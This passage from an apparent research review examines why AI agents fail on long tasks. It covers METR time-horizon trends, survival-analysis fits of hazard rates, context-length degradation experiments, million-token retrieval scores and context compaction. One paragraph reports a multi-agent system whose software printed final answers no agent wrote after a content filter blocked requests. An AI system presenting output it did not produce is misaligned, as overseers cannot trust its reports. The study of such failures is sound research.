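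Wang and colleagues also recorded which remedies could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of them, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting could have caught 43%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have made the same mistake again. The retry formula doesn't fit those runs, because it assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first.

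The results support the view that much of the problem is fixable, but they are judgements about what might have helped. Nobody reran the agents with the remedies in place, and no human checked how reliably Claude had classified the errors. The study also can't show how often agents catch their errors, because it left out runs in which they did so and went on to succeed. Most of the runs were short, with medians of 9 and 33 steps in the two main groups.

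Some of the failures were crashes, not losses of coherence. A text search of the full collection found that 26 of 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One, crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute most of these failures to one of the agents, though a better scaffold would have reported the crash.

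### How fast time horizons are growing

METR's time horizons are the main evidence that agents are improving at longer tasks in general. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. If Sinha and colleagues' formula applied to METR's tasks, a four-month doubling time would mean the error rate fell by seven-eighths each year.

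In August 2025, METR added GPT-5 to its chart at about 2 hours 17 minutes. That December, it added Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice that length. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Higher figures above that level are weak evidence of how much longer a model's tasks could be.

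In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, METR concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

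Time horizons can rise without agents making fewer random errors at each step. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of the growth in horizons could therefore come from models learning to do kinds of work they previously always failed at. That would let agents complete longer tasks, but it would not show that the error rate in the formula had fallen.

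The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may therefore have been easier than it looked. This concern applies less to recent progress, because above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time.

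Long plans may also need a success rate well above 50%. Under the constant-error formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. METR has not measured 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

The trend is weakest outside the well-defined tasks METR used to build its measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Naam argues that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. The two sets of tasks are different, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly, but it does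 cast doubt on using the chart to predict how long an agent could work on an ordinary project.

METR's November results support the same conclusion. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and agents can also catch their own errors most easily in those areas. Choosing a research direction has neither advantage, since it may take months to find out that the choice was wrong.

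## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as tasks get longer?

The formula *p* to the power *t* gives an agent the same chance of failing at step 500 as at step 5. If this chance, called the hazard rate, falls as a task goes on, an agent that gets through the first few hours will probably finish, and long plans are more feasible than the formula implies. If it rises, they are less feasible.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The survival curve *S*(*t*) is the probability of lasting at least until time *t*. The hazard rate, *h*(*t*) = −*S*′(*t*)/*S*(*t*), is the risk of failure per unit of time for something that has lasted until *t*. Several researchers have applied these measures to METR's results, with *t* as the time a task takes a skilled human and *S*(*t*) as an agent's success rate on tasks of that length. The hazard rate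 is then a risk per minute of human work, not per minute or step of the agent's own run.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest survival curve has a constant hazard rate, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that it explained METR's original results on 170 tasks. If *T* is an agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on tasks of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

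This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord suggests this happens because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. That would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's part, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

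If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also implied that the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

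### Hamilton's falling hazard

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*λt*)^*κ*), with hazard rate *h*(*t*) = *κλ*(*λt*)^(*κ*−1)

*λ* sets the overall level of risk, and *κ* sets how the risk changes with task length. When *κ* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises with length if *κ* is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if *κ* is below 1. At *κ* = 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

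Hamilton found that *κ* was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the humans who attempted METR's tasks. Better models had a lower *λ*, but *κ* showed no clear trend. He concluded that larger models fail less often, but their risk of failure doesn't fall during a task the way it does for humans. When he added newer METR data in February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a *λ* similar to humans', but humans still had a lower *κ*.

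The next day, Ord conceded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because every model's *κ* was significantly below 1. The better fit alone wasn't enough, since a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as one with a single number.

To see how much the difference matters, take a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon. The Weibull formula gives a success rate of 0.5 to the power 10^*κ*. The table also shows what happens on shorter tasks:

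| | *κ* = 1 (constant hazard) | *κ* = 0.6 | *κ* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

Among agents with the same 50% horizon, those with a lower *κ* do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. An agent with *κ* = 0.6 would complete about 60 times as many of the longest tasks as one with a constant hazard, but it would still fail 94% of them.

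When *κ* is below 1, cutting the hazard rate by some factor at every point also lengthens every horizon by more than that factor. At *κ* = 0.6, halving the hazard makes the horizons 3.2 times as long, and cutting it by about a third doubles them. In the web version of his 2025 essay, Ord adds that the horizons lengthen by the same factor as the cut whatever the shape of the curve, but this is true only for a constant hazard.

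Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A lower, more human *κ* would produce that pattern, so Ord had expected Hamilton's fit to find one. Instead, the fit gave the model a *κ* like other agents' and a *λ* like humans'. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise because there is little data on any single model. A later test gives his suspicion some support. In March 2026, METR (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

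### Why the human curve is flatter

Ord had noticed in 2025 that people's success rates fall more slowly on longer tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. METR's human participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure had stayed constant, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes, which would support the view that agents are particularly weak on long tasks.

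The human curve may also flatten for other reasons. It combines people of different abilities, and the most able account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer, so the curve would flatten even if each person had a constant hazard. METR says people also failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes METR's view that they had weak incentives to finish the long ones.

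*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the human and AI curves using logistic fits. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2.3 hours, but the model was more reliable than METR's human participants on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, because humans also fail many long tasks. In the logistic fits, the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's curve had become nearly the same as the human slope, whereas Hamilton's Weibull fit still showed a gap. Because the gap depends on the choice of curve, it is weak evidence that humans and agents fail in different ways.

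### Two curves that fit equally well

In Hamilton's own comparison, the Weibull and logistic curves each fitted better for seven models, and the logistic had a slight overall advantage. METR's March note, which included models up to Claude Opus 4.6, also found that the two predicted about equally well.

The logistic and Weibull curves can still disagree widely about tasks far from the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rates of 80% on 15-minute tasks and 50% on 59-minute tasks are enough to determine either curve. For tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, the logistic curve then predicts a success rate of about 9%, the Weibull about 1%, and Ord's original half-life model 0.1%. For a plan much longer than any task in the test, the choice of curve affects the predicted success rate more than most improvements to the AI model would.

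The 99% horizon is just as uncertain. Ord reports that the Weibull estimate is a twentieth of the logistic one and that the data give no reason to prefer either. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with very few broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

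Problems with the tasks can also change the shape of the fitted curve. METR found that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the whole logistic curve shallower. When it counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the fitted 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took people at least 8 hours, but it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. In its March note, METR judged that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. A shallower curve looks like a hazard that falls with task length, so data errors could explain some of the apparent decline.

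### Why single runs may not get safer

Even a perfectly measured curve would not establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as its run goes on. METR records only whether each run succeeded, whereas a medical survival study records when each patient died. An agent that fails an eight-hour task may have made the decisive mistake in the first minute or the last, and either way it counts as a failure at eight hours. Hamilton's conclusion that models "get better over time" therefore relies on comparing different tasks as if they were stages of the same run.

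Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of task, on which an agent has 50% horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 16 hours and 64 hours. Suppose also that within every task the hazard rises in proportion to how far the agent has got, so every run becomes more dangerous as it continues. Averaging the five kinds gives the middle column here:

| Task length | Average success rate | Constant hazard with the same success rate at 4 hours |
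|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 69% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 49% | 49% |
| 16 hours | 29% | 6% |
| 64 hours | 10% | 0.001% |

The average success rate declines much more slowly than it would with a constant hazard. A Weibull curve through the 4-hour and 16-hour figures has a *κ* of about 0.4, which looks like a steeply falling hazard, but the hazard doesn't fall during any run in the example. By 16 hours the agent already fails nearly all tasks of the three hardest kinds, so making tasks even longer mainly lowers its success on the other two.

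Ord warned about this in a 2025 footnote on averaging tasks with different hazard rates, but he didn't return to it in his 2026 concession. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves the general result that, with a suitable spread of difficulty, a Weibull curve with shape number *κ* across tasks can come from runs whose own shape number, *k*, is *κ* or higher. A fitted *κ* of 0.6 therefore rules out *k* = 0.5, but allows a slowly falling hazard (*k* = 0.8), a constant one (*k* = 1) or a rising one (*k* = 2).

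Longer tasks may also be harder from the start. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 episodes, ten models had average success rates of 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. DeepSeek V3's early failure rate rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones. *Beyond pass@1* takes this as a sign that one error leads to another. But an early failure happens before many errors can accumulate, so the rise could equally mean that the longest tasks were harder to begin with.

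### What repeated runs reveal

Tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given model, as the averaging explanation requires. A single success curve can't show this, but METR's repeated runs of each task do. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, repeated runs of a task would often have mixed results. Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if runs were independent and METR's fitted success rates were right. The actual share was 83%.

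Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate *k*. Suppose that a task has difficulty *Z* and that the agent's chance of completing it is exp(−*Zt*^*k*). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of that:

exp(−2*Zt*^*k*) = exp(−*Z*(2^(1/*k*)*t*)^*k*)

Two successes on a task of length *t* are therefore as likely as one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. If the hazard is constant (*k* = 1), succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is 1.4 hours long if *k* = 2 and four hours long if *k* = 0.5. The same relationship holds for averages over many tasks if the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

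Zhao found no model in either of METR's two data releases whose 95% interval for *k* was entirely below 1, so there was no clear sign that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The intervals for the five frontier models in the older release were entirely above 1. In the newer release, Zhao estimated *k* at about 2.2 for GPT-5 and about 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, though the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended slightly below 1. These results use only pairs of runs that started at different times, because runs launched together might all fail for a shared reason such as a faulty server.

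Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of how often agents succeed four times in a row. If the hazard were constant, the task length at which an agent does this half the time would be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. On average it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. Agents that succeed once are more likely to succeed again than a constant hazard in every task would predict, which also implies a *k* above 1 in Zhao's model.

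This evidence suggests that the risk rises, but it depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. If runs agree for some reason other than the task's difficulty, the method overestimates *k*. The result also weakens when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times, as none of the ten frontier models in the newer release then has an interval for *k* entirely above 1. The paper is a single-author preprint. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

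A *k* above 1 could also arise without agents deteriorating during a run, if the difficulty of a task for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. To read *k* as a change within a run, Zhao has to assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is like a complete one-hour task. METR never tests the same task at several lengths, so its data can't show whether that is true.

### Looking inside the run

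The more direct approach is to find out when each run goes wrong. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two annotators independently located the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. A mistake counted even if the agent later recovered from it. The study also identifies silent failures, in which the last step is correct but the task remains unsolved. Labels like these let researchers compare how likely an error is after a correct step and after an incorrect one.

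The answer may depend on whether researchers count the decisive mistake or the visible failure. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which failures tended to start early but show symptoms late. The risk of making the decisive mistake could therefore fall during a run while the risk of visibly failing rises. In Wang and colleagues' larger collection, half the decisive mistakes came in the first 18% of the run. If the risk of such a mistake were constant and the same for every run, that would imply that only about 2% of runs succeeded, so decisive mistakes may well be more common early on. But a mixture of ordinary tasks and very hard ones, which agents fail almost immediately, would produce the same pattern.

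The evidence is clearer about what happens after a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely in some models, and Mittal found that step accuracy was lower late in a run. These findings don't rule out a low, steady risk of failure for an agent whose run has gone well so far. But a monitor that detects only whether the agent is still working can't show that the run has gone well, because the agent may already have made the mistake that will cause it to fail.

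Zhao proposes an experiment that could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give agents progressively longer portions of the same task, run each portion several times, and plant errors in some of the runs. If success fell faster than it would under a constant hazard even without planted errors, that would be evidence that the work itself becomes riskier as a run continues. If success fell that fast only after planted errors, the problem would be that agents fail to recover from mistakes, and better error checking could do more to extend a run.

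## Does a longer context by itself make an agent worse?

An agent's context keeps growing even when the agent makes no mistakes. If length alone makes a model worse, the risk of failure will rise during every long run, and catching errors won't prevent it. This is hard to test because longer inputs usually also contain harder tasks, earlier mistakes, and passages easily mistaken for the relevant one.

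### How relevant text gets outweighed

When a transformer processes a token, it scores how relevant each token in view is. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Each weight is the exponential of the token's score, divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If one relevant token scores Δ higher than each of *n* irrelevant ones, its weight is

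*e*^Δ / (*e*^Δ + *n*)

With Δ = 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep its share constant, Δ has to grow by about 2.3 each time the context becomes ten times longer. Real models do this calculation many times in parallel and over many layers, so the formula shows why a longer context makes it harder to keep attention on the relevant token, but not how much accuracy a model loses.

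Text that resembles the relevant passage takes much more attention weight away from it than unrelated text does. In the same example, one distractor that scores only 1 below the right token takes as much weight as about 8,100 irrelevant tokens. Older versions of a fact can take even more. If an agent has edited a file ten times, its context may hold ten versions, and if they all score equally, the current one gets only a tenth of their combined weight. The model then has to use their order to tell which is current.

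Position also affects the scores, partly because models get less practice at connecting passages that are far apart.

### From finding a sentence to using it

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu and colleagues, found that models were worse at using information from the middle of a long input than from its beginning or end. The usual long-context test at the time was the needle in a haystack, in which a model answers a question about one sentence hidden in a long document. Models soon got nearly perfect scores, partly because the question often repeated the sentence's words.

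Later tests were harder. RULER's (2024) tasks include following a variable through several assignments and answering questions from a large set of documents. NoLiMa (2025) avoids shared words between the question and the hidden sentence. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives an example where the question is which character has been to Helsinki and the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. About 72% of the questions in NoLiMa need outside knowledge of this kind, so it tests knowledge as well as search.

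The weakness in the middle doesn't appear in every test. Chroma placed hidden sentences at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. But when models had to copy a long string of repeated words with one odd word in it, they were more likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came early.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma sells search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts have weaknesses. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In the main experiment, models had to answer a question using a sentence hidden in irrelevant text. The question and the sentence stayed the same while the amount of irrelevant text grew. Performance declined with length, and it declined faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. Chroma presents the declines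 as curves and gives no single figure for their size.

Distractors made the decline worse. In one test, the model had to recall the best writing advice the narrator received from a college classmate. The sentence with the answer said to write every week. The distractors included advice from a professor and advice from the classmate that the narrator no longer considered the best. One distractor reduced accuracy, and four reduced it further.

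All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. The shuffled and original texts contained the same number of irrelevant tokens, so length can't explain the difference, and Chroma doesn't know the cause.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. Models received either the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extract, and the gap remained when models reasoned before answering. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat did not contain two dates that were in it. The comparison is realistic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because only the full history required models to search for the relevant parts.

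The copying task is weaker evidence about long contexts. At around 500 to 750 words, a tiny part of their context windows, some Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input. The output also grew with the input, so the problem may have been writing long, repetitive text.

### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They took short problems that models could usually solve and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question. The problems covered school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

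Du and colleagues first used essays as filler and checked whether two small open models could still find the information. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Recitation and problem-solving were tested separately, so the model may not have retrieved the information when solving a problem, even if it could recite it when asked.

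They then removed the distraction. With blank space as filler, Llama's accuracy on the addition task still fell by 48 percentage points. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so that the open models could not attend to it at all. The only difference from the short problem was the distance between the information and the question. These are the accuracies without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it:

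| Model | Filler | Addition | Mathematics | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Masked | 97% → 47% | 86% → 67% | 63% → 42% | 57% → 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Masked | 66% → 32% | 65% → 49% | 54% → 42% | 35% → 27% |
| GPT-4o | Blank space | 100% → 100% | 88% → 81% | 82% → 81% | 68% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Blank space | 100% → 100% | 83% → 89% | 82% → 78% | 86% → 84% |

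Attention spread too thinly can't explain the masked results, since masked tokens receive no attention. Du and colleagues attribute the decline to a positional bias that models acquire in training. The distance between the information and the question doesn't fully explain the decline, because accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when they put the information right next to the question and added blank space before both.

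GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost much less, and Gemini improved at mathematics. Du and colleagues also report that Claude's score fell 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, but their Claude figures for addition and programming are identical, which suggests a copying error. Length therefore had a clear effect on two small models and a modest effect on two larger ones.

With essays as filler, Mistral's accuracy on math problems fell from 71% to 36% at about 26,000 tokens. Accuracy rose back to 67% when the model first recited the relevant information and then solved the problem from a fresh prompt containing only that information. An agent could do something similar with its notes if it can tell which information is relevant.

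### Agents with unrelated work in their history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested the effect of longer context on agents that browse live websites. They split each of 56 tasks into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then finding restaurants near "that airport". Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They also moved the browser to the page where the last unrelated task had ended.

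GPT-4.1 succeeded 44.4% of the time with no unrelated tasks, but only 2.7% of the time at 150,000 tokens. Chung and colleagues summarise the overall result as a fall from 40–50% to under 10%, but that is the worst case. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell less, from 46.2% to 21.2%.

Loops were the most common failure for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, ending about 44% and 43% of attempts. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 more often ran out of steps while still exploring, frequently on the wrong site or the wrong part of a site. Agents that got stuck in a loop had difficulty escaping, even though their instructions told them how. The mix of failures showed no clear trend with context length, so the study doesn't establish that longer histories make loops a larger share of failures.

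Many agents also failed to return to the original task. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a survey of agent failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) mainly blame lost objectives and loops rather than outright retrieval failure. But Chung and colleagues' data suggest that retrieval was a major factor. They counted retrieval as successful if the agent returned to the right website, and by that standard it failed in 77% of GPT-4.1's unsuccessful attempts and about half of o4-mini's. Often the agent continued the most recent unrelated task. For instance, an agent asked for a theme park's map might keep looking for restaurants on Yelp.

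The experiment changed several things besides length. Without the unrelated tasks, the agent could continue from where it had stopped, but with them it had to work out what "that airport" referred to, leave an irrelevant page, and ignore a more recent task. A fairer test of length would insert the same misleading task each time and vary only the amount of neutral text.

The behaviour may also have changed in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost the original request, and that Astra does this less, but it gives no measurement of the improvement.

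*LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their contexts grow, describes other failures that rarely appear in short contexts. In one example, an agent had to find every product that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match, and wrongly concluded it had searched the whole catalogue. Agents also retrieved correct values but later wrote different ones into their code. In a long plan, either mistake could go unnoticed. For example, an agent has no reason to repeat a search it believes it has finished.

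A context can become cluttered long before it is full. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) reports that the text description of a single web page often takes 20,000 to 80,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the next click. It proposes that agents reread the page only when something important has changed.

But loops and repeated actions may have causes other than a long context. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given human-written plans still succeeded only 36.4% of the time. About a third of their actions changed nothing on the page, and actions repeated more than three times accounted for 10.4% of failures. These agents had trouble turning sensible instructions into the correct actions, and cleaning up their history might not fix that.

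### A few hundred tokens in the wrong place

In Serval's ledger experiment, Qwen3-8B never lost count with only its ordinary history, but it lost count in all 20 runs of 400 steps when the software added a small block of text before each new record. Its error rate on individual records stayed about the same, at 0.58% with an irrelevant block and 0.77% with no block.

Prompt length doesn't explain this well. At step 100, the median prompt had about 5,900 tokens without a block, 6,700 with the irrelevant block, and 6,250 with a shorter block that listed the codes already seen. The model made its first counting error earlier with the shorter block, at a median of step 18, compared with step 114 for the longer one. Without either block, it was still counting correctly at step 400, when its history was far longer.

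Although the list of codes disrupted the count, it also cut errors in recognising repeated records to about a quarter of their usual rate. Serval then replaced the real codes with ones that never appeared in the ledger, keeping the layout the same. The model lost count about as early and as often as with the real codes, so the layout may have mattered more than the content, but the test was too imprecise to settle this.

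Repeating the task's rules before every step, to stop the agent forgetting them, did not help either. In all eight runs on the main test machine, the model's first error in recognising repeats came within 25 steps. A scaffold that adds reminders or search results can therefore cause new errors while preventing others. Serval tested the added blocks on only one small model, with its reasoning mode off, so the effects may differ in size for frontier agents.

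### Models with million-token windows

Many frontier models released in 2026 accept about a million tokens. Developers often test them with MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third. It is a good test of whether a model can tell similar items apart by their order.

The results vary widely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, and R&D World gives Google's figures for Gemini 3 Pro. allthings.how compares Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, using figures it attributes to Anthropic's system card. The GPT-5.5 score comes from SoylentNews, and the other two scores come from OpenAI.

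| Model | Shorter input | About 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128,000) | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 76–78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% |

Developers reported most of these figures themselves, and the test settings may differ. But the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Astra is too large to be explained by settings alone, and it suggests that models don't have to do badly at a million tokens.

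Opus 4.7 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on MRCR, a test of long-context retrieval, but scored higher on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro (64.3%, up from 53.4%). A model can evidently become a better coding agent while getting worse at this kind of retrieval, perhaps because most coding tasks don't require it to pick one of eight similar passages out of a million tokens.

Even Astra's score would be too low for a plan that depended on many such retrievals. If each retrieval had a 96.3% chance of being right, and nobody corrected the errors, the chance of an error-free run would fall to about half after 18 retrievals. An agent can avoid most of these retrievals by keeping the current version of each fact in a file.

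### Does the architecture make it permanent?

The number of token pairs grows with the square of the context length, but a model with enough computing power can process every pair and still be accurate. As the context grows, relevant tokens must also score further above the rest to keep their share of the attention weight, but the required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length. Going from 10,000 tokens to a million adds about 4.6 to the gap, and nothing in the attention formula prevents a model from learning to produce the larger gap.

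Developers are also changing how attention works. *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark for database queries, describes two such changes in models it tested. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects a small subset of tokens for the model to attend to. Another model, based on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, combines layers that see only the nearest 128 tokens with layers that see everything, in a ratio of six to one. Leaving out irrelevant tokens removes their share of the attention weight, but the model can't use a relevant token that the selection leaves out. According to SoylentNews, DeepSeek's method still compares every pair of tokens to decide which to keep, so the computation in that step still grows quadratically with context length.

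Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with a window of 4 million tokens. The start-up claims that the model's computation per token stays constant as the input grows. It reports a score of 92.6% on RULER at full length, but 68% on LongBench V2, which it presents as a test of reasoning over long material. The two tests are too different for the gap to measure context rot, but a high retrieval score doesn't guarantee equally good reasoning.

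Context rot also can't explain every failure in a long run. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business, breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up. Mittal found that success declined as the number of steps grew, even when a single prompt contained all the operations. Both results suggest that some failures would remain with a larger or better-used window, though neither rules out harm from a cluttered context.

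Some confusion between versions would remain with any architecture. If an agent's context contains two conflicting instructions and nothing indicates which is current, even a model that reads every token perfectly can only guess which to follow. The scaffold could prevent this by recording when each instruction arrived and whether a later one replaced it.

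## What is lost when an agent's context is summarized

Compaction keeps an agent's context short, which should reduce context rot, but it leaves the agent with only the information in the summary. How much this limits a long run depends on what information is left out and whether the agent can recover it.

### One compaction, step by step

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex agent compacts its history. When the number of tokens in use passes a threshold below the size of the context window, Codex sends the model the whole conversation with a fixed prompt to summarize it. The agent then continues with the summary in place of the conversation. Agents often keep the full record on disk, but later calls to the model don't include it.

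In one example, a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The agent reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the context past the threshold for summarization. If the summary leaves out the test results, the agent may not know what still fails. If it leaves out the patch, the agent may forget that it had already decided on a fix.

Salle and colleagues used a typical summary prompt in their experiments with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. The prompt asks for the work done so far, the files involved, the next steps and the reasons for important decisions, and for any user requests, constraints or preferences that should persist. The new context then contains the summary, an instruction to continue, and the system prompt, which the scaffold sends with every call. A rule in the system prompt therefore survives every compaction,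 but a rule in the user's first message is lost unless the summary repeats it.

Most scaffolds wait to compact the context until the window is 90–95% full. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact much earlier, after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads. Compacting earlier reduces context rot but requires more compactions in a run of the same length.

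### Why losses accumulate

When the context fills up again, the model summarizes its previous summary together with everything that has happened since. Summarizing the full record each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Codex builds each summary on the last one and shows users a warning that repeated summarization can make the model less accurate.

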